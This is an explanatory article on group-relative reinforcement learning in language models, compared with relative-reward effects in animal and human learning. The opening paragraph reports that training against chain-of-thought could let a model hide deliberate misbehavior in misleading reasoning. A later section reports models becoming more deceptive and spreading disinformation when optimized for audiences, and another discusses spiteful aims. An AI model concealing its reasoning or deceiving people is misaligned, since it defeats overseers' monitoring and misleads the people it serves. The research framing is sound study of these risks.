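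Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses similar accidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It warns that if a model's written reasoning is misleading, developers may mistake deliberate misbehavior for an accident. Later models that are first trained on such reasoning could learn the same concealment.

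### Are prohibitions less durable than positive goals?

According to an informal argument about how AI systems acquire values, learned prohibitions are inherently fragile. A baby that has learned to drink juice in front of it will later learn to turn toward juice nearby, and then to find juice in another room. Each skill leads to more juice and so more reinforcement, and the simple reflex grows into planning. A rule against killing doesn't develop this way, because when it works nothing happens, and avoiding one killing doesn't lead to further chances to practice the rule. The system's other goals keep developing, and they may produce plans whose lethal effects are not obvious enough to trigger the rule. The author, who called the argument a matter of guesses and intuitions, recommended training systems to protect people instead of merely training them not to kill.

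Critics replied that the important difference is how much the reward varies with the policy's choices. Near a glass of juice, some actions earn a reward and others don't. A system that stays far from any chance of killing gets the same reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing more about the rule. But the same is true of a system that always carries juice, or one in a desert with no juice. And where it is easy to kill someone by accident, training would keep updating the prohibition, which could become more sophisticated.

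The mathematics of group-relative training supports this reply. Penalizing harm by 1 and rewarding its absence by 1 give identical advantages, because subtracting the group average cancels the difference. RLOO weights a prompt by p(1 − p), the variance of a right-or-wrong reward with success rate p. A rule that the policy follows 99.9 percent of the time therefore gets 1/250 of the weight of one it follows half the time, and a positive goal that it achieves 99.9 percent of the time gets the same small weight.

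The author answered that this equivalence holds for optimal policies, but real policies depend on the path of training, and rewards and penalties may strengthen different habits along the way. This is a fair point when the baseline is fixed, because a fixed baseline can determine whether a policy commits to an action or keeps trying others. The argument is weaker when the baseline is the group's own average.

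Protecting people may be a more durable training goal than obeying a prohibition. Protection comes in degrees and is rarely complete, so better and worse attempts continue to earn different rewards. Once the policy reliably obeys a prohibition, its rewards stop differing unless developers create new differences, as PEARL does by starting the policy partway through a bad answer.

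## Relative reward in animal and human learning

Animals also judge a reward against what they expected. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana under one of two cups. On some trials he secretly swapped the banana for lettuce, which the monkeys normally accepted as a reward. The monkeys picked up the correct cup but often left the lettuce. They searched for the banana and sometimes shrieked at the people watching.

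Elliott saw something similar in rats that year. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* describes how rats used to finding bran mash at the end of a maze ran more slowly and entered more blind alleys when they got sunflower seeds instead. They also ran more slowly than rats that had always received seeds. Psychologists call this successive negative contrast, in which an animal responds less to a reduced reward than animals that never had anything better. In positive contrast, an animal responds more to an increased reward than animals that always had it.

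Crespi (1942) trained rats to run down an alley for food. Some ran for 1 small pellet and others for 256, and he then switched both groups to 16. The rats used to 256 pellets soon ran more slowly than rats that had been trained on 16, and the rats used to 1 pellet ran faster. He called these the depression and elation effects.

Many later experiments give animals sugar water and measure their licking. In *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions*, mice that were switched from 32 percent sucrose to 4 percent licked in shorter bursts than mice that had only ever had 4 percent. The effect usually fades as the animal gets used to the new reward. Here it lasted longer in mice that handlers had picked up by the tail, which mice dislike, than in mice they had moved in a tunnel.

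### Is positive contrast real?

Negative contrast has replicated well, at least in rats, but the overshoot after an increase is harder to reproduce. Crespi stopped running his comparison rats when he changed the rewards, and critics pointed out that the rats switched to a larger reward could have sped up because they had more practice. Di Lollo and Lumsden (1962), in *The Crespi Effect*, repeated the experiment with comparison rats that kept running. Rats that already run for a large reward may also be close to their top speed, which leaves little room for others to overtake them.

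*Effects of varying sucrose reinforcers and amobarbital sodium on positive contrast* (Rabin, 1975) lists Di Lollo and Lumsden's study among those in which positive contrast was harder to replicate than negative contrast. In most of the successful demonstrations, the rats had tasted the large reward earlier, so the increase ended a period of deprivation. Relief from frustration could therefore explain the extra speed.

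Rabin therefore tested rats that had never had the large reward. They ran 60 trials for 20 or 200 licks of 5 or 20 percent sucrose, and then all ran 30 trials for the large reward, 200 licks of the 20 percent solution. The three groups whose reward had increased ran faster than the group that had received the large reward throughout, but only one of the three drank at a higher rate than that group.

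Rabin reports that the rats were already running faster near the goal on the first trial after the change. If so, they sped up before they had tasted the larger reward, which elation can't easily explain. Her graph shows only daily averages, so she may have meant the first day.

The strongest evidence against positive contrast comes from Annicchiarico, Glueck and colleagues (2016), in *Complex effects of reward upshift on consummatory behavior*. In ten experiments on rats' drinking, they saw it only occasionally. After a switch to a sweeter solution, the rats usually drank more than before but less than rats that had always had the sweeter one. Annicchiarico and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar strong taste put the rats off and masked any elation. When they gave some rats the 12 percent solution for three days before the experiment, those rats later drank as much as the unshifted rats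 but no more.

An unexpectedly good reward can be unwelcome. *Too Good to Be True* describes two rhesus monkeys that saw a food pellet and then received a marshmallow, which they preferred. They took longer to accept it and turned their heads away from it, although they took marshmallows readily when they had been shown one. Positive contrast therefore seems to occur in some procedures, particularly runways, but it is not a general counterpart to negative contrast.

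### Dopamine as a prediction error

Part of the brain's response to reward depends on a similar comparison. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) related recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons to the mathematics of reinforcement learning in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After a light had reliably preceded the juice, they fired at the light instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Schultz and colleagues interpreted this activity as a reward prediction error, the same quantity as a critic's one-step TD error.

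If this signal also trains actions, it serves as an advantage estimate, so the same reward would strengthen an action if the animal had expected less and weaken it if the animal had expected more. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* gives the corresponding learning rule, in which the TD error multiplies ∇log π(a|s), as an advantage does in REINFORCE.

An experiment by Genn and colleagues links dopamine to incentive contrast. According to *A System Computational Model of Implicit Emotional Learning*, they measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward learning, while rats drank 4 percent sucrose. Dopamine rose significantly in rats that had always had this solution, but not in rats used to 32 percent sucrose. The second group also started fewer bouts of licking, so less drinking may explain some of the difference.

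More recent work has traced part of the circuit. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes experiments in which Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard used light to activate one type of neuron in the mouse striatum, a larger region that includes the nucleus accumbens and helps select actions. Dopamine neurons responded with a burst, followed by a delayed inhibition. A burst that tracks the current prediction, followed by inhibition that tracks the previous one, approximately subtracts the old prediction from the new. The same pattern appeared in untrained mice, so the circuit seems able to make this comparison before it has learned anything.

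The team did not test whether activating these neurons changes what mice choose, and other theories of dopamine remain possible. In one, called ANCCR, dopamine signals whether a meaningful event has a causal link to a recent one. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* develops a model in which dopamine mainly sets how fast the animal learns from an error that arises elsewhere. That would make dopamine more like the step size in REINFORCE than like the advantage.

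Treating the striatum as a policy that learns from its own choices is also a problem, because other brain areas can control behavior, and the striatum may then learn from the outcomes of actions it would not have chosen. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* argues that ordinary TD predictions are poorly suited to this situation because they assume that future behavior will resemble the behavior seen during learning. Much the same problem arises when a language model is trained on an older policy's answers.

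### Contrast is more than learning

Prediction errors alone don't explain why Crespi's rats, after their reward was cut, ran more slowly than rats that had always received the smaller reward. Suppose each reward changes a rat's expectation by η times the prediction error, and changes the strength of its running by α times the same error. If both start at zero, the strength always equals α/η times the expectation. In this simple model, a rat moved from 256 pellets to 16 slows down gradually until its expectation reaches 16, and then runs exactly as fast as a rat that always received 16.

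Emotion may also play a role. In the psychologist Abram Amsel's theory, an unexpectedly poor reward causes frustration, which disrupts behavior directly. In *Bar press durations as a reliable and robust measure*, rats whose reward dropped from four pellets to one held the bar down longer when they pressed it, while rats that had always worked for one pellet did not. Merely learning that pressing was worth less does not obviously explain the longer presses.

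Further evidence comes from amobarbital, a sedative that dulls emotional reactions. It abolished positive contrast in the rats Rabin gave it to. But drugged rats that were switched to a larger reward didn't even reach the speed of drugged rats that had always received it, so the drug may simply have slowed their adjustment to the new reward. Rabin doubted that the drug had kept them from noticing the change, because they drank faster on the first trial with the larger reward.

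Disappointed animals may also search for the missing reward, and this searching looks like poorer performance. Tinklepaugh's monkeys plainly searched, and Elliott's rats may have entered more blind alleys because they were looking for the mash.

An animal's surroundings affect what it compares a reward with. *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning* gave rats 32 percent sucrose in one setting and 4 percent in another, then 4 percent in both. The rats licked in shorter bursts in the setting where they had previously had the stronger solution, but only for the first two minutes. They drank about the same total amount in both settings, so contrast mainly changed how much they seemed to like the solution. The rats evidently had a separate expectation for each setting, much as a critic predicts a different value for each state.

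### Separate pathways for gains and losses

A softmax policy combines the effects of good and bad outcomes in one logit per action. The brain may keep them partly separate. In the striatum, neurons in the direct pathway promote an action and neurons in the indirect pathway suppress it. Dopamine excites the direct pathway and inhibits the indirect one. According to *A Dual Role Hypothesis of the Cortico-Basal-Ganglia Pathways*, it does this immediately by changing how readily the neurons respond, and over the long term by changing the strength of their connections. A fall in dopamine could therefore slow a disappointed rat before it has learned anything.

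An influential model called OpAL, for Opponent Actor Learning, gives each action a "Go" weight *G* and a "NoGo" weight *N*. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* gives its update rules, where δ is the reward minus the predicted reward:

G ← G + αGδ

N ← N − αNδ

A better outcome than expected raises *G* and lowers *N*, and a worse one does the reverse. Each change is proportional to the current weight, so *G* becomes most sensitive to differences among actions that often succeed, and *N* to differences among actions that often fail.

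*On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* (Jaskir and Frank, 2023) built on this with a version called OpAL*. The model estimates how rich the environment is and uses dopamine to amplify the better-suited pathway. If two actions pay off 80 and 70 percent of the time, the model relies more on *G*; if they pay off 30 and 20 percent of the time, it relies more on *N*. In the paper's simulations, this produced more reward than several standard learning algorithms. It is more flexible than training with a fixed extra weight on failures, because the balance between gains and losses depends on how often the learner succeeds.

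However, every update with a nonzero error shrinks the product of *G* and *N*, multiplying it by 1 − α²δ². Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the prediction stays at 0.5, and α is 0.2. Each success then multiplies *G* by 1.1 and each failure by 0.9, so one success and one failure together reduce *G* by 1 percent. After 100 trials, *G* is about 61 percent of its starting value, and after 1,000 it is less than 1 percent. *N* shrinks in the same way, so the choices become nearly random.

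The journal *eLife* initially rejected Jaskir and Frank's OpAL* paper because of such concerns, and accepted it after revisions. OpAL* slows its learning over time to protect its weights. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer still objected that an animal with this mechanism could not adapt when rewards changed. The same reviewer suspected that OpAL* outperformed Q-learning, a common algorithm, mainly because its critic counted every past outcome, however old.

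The role of each pathway is also unsettled. *Many roads to minimizing regret* (Hewson, Jaskir and Frank, 2025) compares OpAL* with a rival model in which the two pathways together represent the average and the variability of rewards, and dopamine's response to novelty guides exploration.

### Choices carried into a new context

Learning by comparison can lead people to make choices that lose money. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015), people learned which of two symbols to choose. In some pairs, one symbol won 50 cents 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent of the time. In other pairs, the symbols lost 50 cents at those same two rates.

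People learned to avoid losses about as well as they learned to win. This is puzzling if only actual rewards strengthen a choice, since the best possible outcome in a losing pair of options is zero. Palminteri and colleagues explained it with a model that learns the average outcome of each pair and subtracts it as a baseline. If a losing pair costs 25 cents on average, an outcome of zero counts as a gain of 25 cents.

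The side effect appeared when the researchers mixed symbols from different pairs. A symbol that lost 50 cents a quarter of the time cost 12.5 cents per choice on average, and one that won 50 cents a quarter of the time earned 12.5 cents. Yet when people had seen the outcomes of both symbols in each pair during learning, they tended to prefer the losing symbol, which had been the better of its pair.

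Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017) found that people made similar errors when options appeared in new combinations. In their brain scans, activity in the striatum resembled a prediction error for an option's value relative to the alternative it had been paired with. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) extended the result to pairs whose rewards differed tenfold in size.

The largest test was by Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021), with 800 participants in eight versions of the task. In each pair, one option paid out with a probability of 75 percent and the other with a probability of 25 percent. The payout was 10 points in the rich pair and 1 point in the poor pair. When participants later had to choose between the worse option of the rich pair and the better option of the poor pair, they picked the rich one less than half the time, although its expected value was more than three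 times as high.

The table shows two ways this could happen. One subtracts the pair's average, as RLOO does with a group of answers. The other rescales each outcome to the range of outcomes in its pair, so the best counts as 1 and the worst as 0.

| Option | Average points | Minus the pair's average | Rescaled to the pair's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich pair, better | 7.50 | +2.50 | 0.75 |
| Rich pair, worse | 2.50 | −2.50 | 0.25 |
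| Poor pair, better | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| Poor pair, worse | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Subtraction and rescaling both make the better option of the poor pair look superior to the worse option of the rich pair. Subtraction still favors the rich pair's better option over the poor pair's, while full rescaling makes the two equal. Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri argued for rescaling. They also found that errors increased when they made the learning phase easier, for example by showing the outcomes of both options. People who had learned each pair better thus did worse when the pairs were mixed, so the errors are hard to explain as poor learning.

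Other explanations don't require people to rescale rewards. Molinaro and Collins (2023) proposed that people also give themselves an internal reward for reaching their current goal, such as getting the better of two outcomes. A 1-point win and a 10-point win then both count as successes.

People might also store which option to choose instead of what each option is worth. A softmax policy makes the same error for this reason. With two options, every update raises one logit by as much as it lowers the other. If both logits start at zero, the better option's usually ends above zero and the worse option's below it, however much reward the pair gives. Comparing logits across pairs then favors the better option of a low-reward pair over the worse option of a high-reward pair, even if the algorithm used no baseline. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* objects to calling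 such a learner "value-free" because total reward still determines the size and direction of each update. That is true during training, but the final logits do not show how much reward each pair gave.

These accounts make overlapping predictions, and more than one may be right. For example, a mixture of absolute and relative value best fit the data from the 2018 experiments.

### Extinction and renewal

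Withholding a reward altogether is the extreme case of reducing it, and Papini's *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates* reviews the two together. If a rat gets food for pressing a lever and the food stops, the rat gradually stops pressing. This is called extinction. Emotion seems to contribute to it as well, since rats on the sedative in Rabin's experiment kept running for longer without a reward.

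In the simple model above, extinction erases what the animal learned. The strength of an action is always proportional to the expected reward, so when the expectation returns to zero, the strength does too. In real animals, an extinguished response often comes back after a rest, as Pavlov observed in dogs, and it can also return when the surroundings change.

The psychologist Mark Bouton has studied this second kind of return, called renewal, since the 1970s. Bouton and Bolles (1979) taught rats in one chamber that a signal predicted a shock. They then presented the signal without shocks in a different chamber until the rats stopped reacting to it. When the rats encountered the signal again in the original chamber, their fear returned.

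Bouton and colleagues later found the same with rats that pressed a lever for food. If the rats learned in one setting and went through extinction in another, pressing returned when they were back in the first. Pressing also returned, more weakly, when learning and extinction both took place in one setting and the test was in a new one. A separate expectation for the original setting could explain the first result but not the second, so the original learning must carry over to new places better than extinction does. Bouton concluded that extinction is largely new learning tied to its context, including the time at which it happened, and that it leaves much of the original learning intact.

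Renewal also occurs when a response has been punished, not only when it has stopped being rewarded. Bouton and Schepers (2015) let rats press a lever for food in one setting, then punished the presses with mild shocks in another until the rats rarely pressed. Pressing recovered when the rats left the setting where they had been shocked.

Extinction may still erase some learning, particularly early in life. Yap and Richardson (2007) found that rats that learned a fear and lost it at about 16 days old did not show renewal, whereas rats about a week older did.

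## Whether training by comparison changes what a model pursues or attends to

GRPO makes an answer more likely only if it earns more than the average of its group. People who learn from pairs of options come to value each option relative to its partner, but in most current training GRPO gives a model no incentive to outdo others, because each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. When rewards depend on the whole group, however, subtracting the group mean changes the objective.

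### Why a group average does not reward rivalry

Suppose a policy samples eight answers to a mathematics problem and a checker marks each one. The policy writes each answer without seeing the other seven, and nothing in one answer can change the marks of the rest. A student graded on a curve can gain by hiding a library book that classmates need, but here the only way to raise an answer's advantage is to write one that earns a higher reward.

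Each answer's reward is independent of the others, so subtracting the group mean gives the same average update as subtracting a fixed baseline, apart from a constant factor and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a model trained with a group mean ends up with different aims from one trained with a fixed baseline, the difference must therefore come from noise or from departures from the plain formula, such as clipping.

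A model may know from its training data that developers compare its answers with others to the same prompt. This doesn't change the incentive, because the answer with the highest reward also has the highest advantage, whatever the other answers are.

The model might come to pursue the task, the score, or something that merely accompanied both during training, and this argument does not establish which. The claim is only that subtracting the group mean does not favor a competitive version of any of these aims.

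### When the reward is itself a comparison

Some rewards are already based on comparisons between answers before the algorithm subtracts a baseline. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models to write long texts, rewards each answer for how it fares against other answers to the same query. *AffectOmni* (2026), which trains models to reason about emotion in social scenes and art, shows a judge model all the answers in a group and asks for relative scores from 1 to 10. Judges that score answers one at a time tend to give similar scores to answers of different quality.

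If an answer's reward is the share of pairwise comparisons it wins, every win is another answer's loss. The group's average reward is therefore always one half, however good the answers become. For this reason, *Tournament-GRPO* used training rewards only to check that the scoring worked normally, and measured progress with separate tests.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that within-group win rates are harmless on their own. Up to a constant factor, the average update is the one that raises an answer's chance of beating a fresh answer from the current policy. If the judge prefers better answers, they become more likely. If its preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the update is not the gradient of any objective, and the policy may never settle.

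A win rate also ignores margins. Suppose a routine answer always has quality 5, while a risky one has quality 6 with 60 percent probability and quality 0 otherwise. The risky answer wins 60 percent of their comparisons, although its average quality is only 3.6. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes a similar problem in contests between programs, where prizes for only the top places can make high-risk strategies too attractive.

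Competing for an audience can encourage behavior worse than risk-taking. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models for success with simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. But a seller without competitors can also profit from deceiving customers, so these figures do not separate the effect of competition from the effect of rewarding persuasion.

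### How the group mean reverses an incentive

The independence argument fails when one answer can change another's reward. This happens when developers reward variety, for example with a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group.

Suppose a group has K answers whose rewards may depend on one another, and the same reward rule applies to every answer. Let own(y) be the average reward of an answer y, and let ext(y) be the average total reward of the other K − 1 answers when y is in the group. Gao and colleagues call ext(y) the answer's externality.

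RLOO's advantage is an answer's reward minus the average reward of its groupmates. Averaged over everything except the answer itself, this is

own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)

GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives the same expression times (K − 1)/K. The gradient of the group's total reward, by contrast, multiplies ∇log π for each answer by the rewards of all K answers, so it credits an answer with

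own(y) + ext(y)

When rewards are independent, an answer's effect on the other answers in its group, ext(y), is the same for every answer and drops out, so the two expressions give the same update. Otherwise, GRPO weights this effect by −1/(K − 1), while the group's objective weights it by +1.

For example, suppose one answer earns 0.1 less than the alternative and lowers each groupmate's reward by 0.3. The whole group is worse off, but the answer's relative credit changes by −0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2, so GRPO strengthens it regardless of group size. Gao and colleagues compare this to natural selection in small populations, where relative success can favor spite, behavior that harms oneself as well as others. They argue that a developer might want to credit an answer for its total effect on the group or only for its own reward, but never for lowering its groupmates' rewards.

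### What happens to a diversity bonus

Suppose each answer in a group of K receives a bonus equal to its average difference from its groupmates. If Φ(y) is the average difference between y and a newly sampled answer, then y's bonus averages Φ(y). Each of the K − 1 groupmates' bonuses also includes its difference from y, with a weight of 1/(K − 1), so y adds another Φ(y) to their total on average. Φ(y) therefore has a weight of 2 in the group's objective, but 1 − 1/(K − 1) in GRPO.

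| Group size K | Weight in the group's objective | Weight in GRPO | Share that GRPO keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 2 | 6/7 | 3/7 |

With two answers, both get the same bonus for differing from each other, so the bonus cancels when the algorithm subtracts their average. In larger groups, the share kept approaches one half but never reaches it. Training without a group baseline would keep one half, because each answer would get credit for its own bonus but not for the bonus it gives to others.

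Developers can compensate by tripling the bonus at K = 4 or multiplying it by 7/3 at K = 8, but no multiplier works at K = 2. Some rewards resist the remedy at any group size. One method, DARLING, multiplies an answer's quality *q* by 1 + λd, where *d* is its average distance from its groupmates and λ sets the importance of diversity. With two answers, GRPO's advantage for the first is then

½ (q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd)

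Two equally good answers get zero advantage, whether they are identical or completely different. If one is better, raising the diversity weight λ strengthens it more, most of all when the two answers are very different, so the model loses diversity faster.

### Crediting answers for the whole group

Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, gives answer *k* the advantage

R(group) − (K/(K − 1)) R(group without k)

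where R is the total reward, recomputed for the smaller group in the second term. This is a form of difference reward, with a factor that allows for the different group sizes. The subtracted term does not involve answer *k*, so it meets Williams's condition. For pairwise bonuses, the calculation reuses distances that the reward already requires. With two answers, removing one leaves no pair to compare, so the method estimates the missing baseline from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch.

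The main test used survey questions from many countries. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the goal was to reproduce the distribution of human answers. The reward for an answer was twice the share of real respondents who chose it, minus the share of the other answers in its group that were the same. The group's average reward is highest when the model's distribution matches the human one.

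With two answers per question, the penalty for agreement applies to both or neither, so it cancels. That leaves only each option's popularity, so GRPO should always push the model toward the most popular option. The middle column of the table shows the calculated result for an example in which 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent of people choose the four options. The last column shows the error measured on 510 questions held out of training, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's share and people's share for each option.

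| Training | Calculated shares in the example (%) | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 0.20 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.49 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 72.5, 27.5, 0, 0 | 0.18 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 67.5, 32.5, 0, 0 | 0.18 |
| REINFORCE, no group baseline | 63.3, 33.3, 3.3, 0 | 0.13 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 45, 30, 15, 10 | 0.08 |

GRPO with two answers made the model much worse than before training. At least 90 percent of the trained model's samples agreed on 97 percent of the test items, compared with 17 percent of items for the untrained model. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help, and the error was 0.51. Larger groups did not fix the problem either. Team-GRPO's error stayed between 0.07 and 0.08 at all three group sizes.

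The same pattern appeared in open-ended writing with DARLING's type of reward and two answers per prompt. The untrained model gave an average of 4.3 distinct answers in ten tries. GRPO reduced this to 2.7, and Team-GRPO raised it slightly to 4.6. When the prompt asked for a random prime number below 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten tries, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. However, GRPO's first answers were better, with an average quality of 9.0 compared with 8.5 for Team-GRPO.

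### A tournament without rivals

These experiments show that the group mean can change which behavior training favors, but not that a model learns to compete. In the survey test with K = 2, GRPO computed exactly the same advantages as it would have if the reward were popularity alone, with no penalty for agreement. That simpler reward doesn't compare answers, so the update cannot have taught the model anything about rivals that the simpler reward would not.

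Gao and colleagues prove a related result for larger groups. For symmetric bonuses such as this one, GRPO's advantages in every group are proportional to those Team-GRPO would give with a smaller bonus. The same updates can therefore be described as a tournament with a large diversity bonus or as teamwork with a small one, so we can infer little from the description about what the trained model pursues. This equivalence does not extend to asymmetric rewards like DARLING's, but with those rewards, too, the policy generates each answer without access to the others.

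Comparative aims are more plausible when agents can observe and affect one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. The Center advises developers not to select agents for relative performance in multi-agent tasks, because this could select for spite.

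Group-relative training could do this by accident if developers put the players of one game in the same group. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. After subtracting the average of the two players' rewards, a lone defector gets +2.5, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, so players no longer have reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Gao and colleagues point out that multi-agent versions of GRPO avoid the problem when they take their baseline from separate episodes.

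No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether group-relative training gives language models comparative aims. The closest work measures such aims without tracing them to a training method. *neuralFOMO* (2025) examined whether models change their decisions when they learn that another model did better. Some models mainly maximized their own payoff, while others favored an advantage over their opponent. The results varied with context and opponent.

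To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same independent rewards, using a group mean as the baseline for some and a fixed baseline for others. Each copy could then choose either 5 points for itself and 5 for another model, or 4 for itself and 1 for the other. If the independence argument is right, the copies' choices should differ little. To check that the test can detect spite, researchers could train another copy on games where the baseline is the players' own average.

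### Which cues the policy learns to use

Two baselines that give the same average update can still lead policies to rely on different information, because each update uses a limited sample. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studied this by training some agents on advantages and others on raw action values (an action's expected return with no baseline subtracted).

In one task, an agent had to collect a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. It could observe its location and whether it had the key. It earned 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without, minus 0.01 per step. During training it always started near the key. A competent agent therefore always has the key by the time it gets close to the door, so it can choose its moves by location alone. An agent that does this will fail if a test starts it next to the door without the key.

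The table shows the values for moving toward the door from location 6, the last location before it. The advantages come from a critic whose input includes the agent's location but not whether the agent has the key.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | With key: raw value, advantage | Without key: raw value, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1, +0.305 | 0, −0.695 |
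| 70% | 98.2% | 1, +0.040 | 0, −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1, +0.006 | 0, −0.994 |

With raw values, every routine success strengthens the move by the same amount, and going to the door without the key causes no update at all. If training uses advantages instead, routine successes soon cause almost no update and the rare failure causes a large one.

The large penalties in the last column are less informative than they look. When the policy acts at random, turning back without the key is the right choice, yet its advantage is −0.657, almost as bad as that of going on to the door. The critic's value estimate assumes the agent has the key, so the expected return from either action falls well below it. A critic that took the key into account would give +0.019 for turning back and −0.019 for going on.

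Suau acknowledges that advantages would make no difference if the updates followed the exact gradient. The explanation is that raw values have the same committal effect as a low baseline, so the policy quickly settles into one route and then hardly ever samples situations in which the key matters. As this explanation predicts, larger batches helped agents trained on raw values in two of the three environments, but they had little effect in the third.

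Over ten runs per method, agents trained on advantages did well in the original tasks and in versions that forced them off their usual route. Agents trained on raw values did poorly in the changed versions. In the corridor, only the agents trained on advantages clearly adjusted their moves to whether they had the key. In a maze where a green or purple signal indicated the goal, agents trained on raw values settled on one fixed path for each color. After the start, they largely ignored the signal, presumably because their position already revealed its color. Agents trained on advantages kept using the signal and took a variety of paths.

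Normalizing the advantages in each batch removed the benefit. Suau attributes this to the loss of the scaling shown in the table. But normalization multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor, so it doesn't change the relative sizes of the advantages for routine and rare samples. It does enlarge the nearly zero advantages late in training, so training may keep reinforcing the policy's habits.

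GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also enlarges small advantages, but it is applied within a group of answers to one prompt. Suau tested neither group baselines nor language models. All three environments were small gridworlds that Suau and two colleagues had earlier designed to expose this kind of failure. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks and does not claim that advantages guarantee attention to the right causes.

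### Strengthening the least bad answer

Subtracting a group's average also discards any absolute standard. Adding 10 to every reward for a prompt leaves every advantage unchanged, so the update can't reflect whether the answers were all excellent or all poor. When rewards are graded, a bad answer can get a positive advantage because the others were worse. This can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, since a wrong answer never scores above the average.

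*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question with a numerical example. The method trains a model to write a short thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text. The reward is how much higher the log-probability of the actual next token is with the thought than under a slightly older copy of the model that writes no thought. A negative reward means the thought made the prediction worse.

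In the example, the policy chooses among four harmful thoughts with equal probability. Each advantage is the reward minus the average reward of −0.55, with the result multiplied by 4/3 to match RLOO.

| Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.333 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| −0.60 | −0.067 | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| −0.50 | +0.067 | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| −0.30 | +0.333 | 25.0% | 29.3% |

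The update strengthens two harmful thoughts, but the average reward improves from −0.550 to −0.528. If the policy must choose one of the four, moving probability toward the least harmful is correct.

A baseline of zero would not change the average update. If all rewards were negative, each answer would lose probability when sampled, but the least bad one would still gain over many samples. The sign of an answer's advantage in one group is therefore a poor guide to whether training makes that answer more common.

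Hatamizadeh and colleagues continue the example for two more rounds, assuming that the best thought's reward rises to −0.10 and then to +0.05. If the rewards stayed fixed, the policy would converge on the thought worth −0.30 and still do worse than if it had written nothing. In real training, the method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 30.3 to 36.0 percent. This gain would be surprising if most of the model's thoughts had stayed harmful, but it doesn't show that thoughts that start as the least bad usually become useful.

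The policy in this method cannot produce an empty thought, because every thought must contain at least one token. Suppose it could, and that an empty thought earned a reward of 0. With five equally likely options, the average reward would be −0.44, so the harmful thought worth −0.30 would still gain probability at first. As the empty thought became more common, the average would rise above −0.30 and the harmful thought's probability would begin to fall. A group-relative method can therefore train a policy to output nothing rather than a bad answer, but only if the policy sometimes samples an empty output and the reward ranks it higher.

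### A floor under the baseline

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) restores an absolute standard by setting the baseline to the group mean or a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is higher. An answer below the threshold therefore never gets a positive advantage. Once the group's average passes the threshold, the method works like GRPO and compares correct answers with one another on quality.

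An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to judge pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong. The model rated each solution, and its reward was 1 or 0.5 if it rated the right one higher and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one case, the model preferred the wrong solution and got −1, but its group averaged −1.125, so GRPO gave this mistake an advantage of +0.125. CoRPO, with its threshold of 0, would give it −1. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18 percent of all answers were failures with positive advantages.

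The table shows average accuracy in percent for models trained on one subject and tested on both.

| Training subject | Test subject | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

Models trained with CoRPO scored about 1.5 points lower on the subject they were trained on. Those trained on coding scored 1.5 points higher on mathematics, but those trained on mathematics scored only 0.2 points higher on coding. Garg and colleagues conclude that the floor helps models learn reasoning that transfers between subjects, though the 0.2-point difference is too small to add much support.

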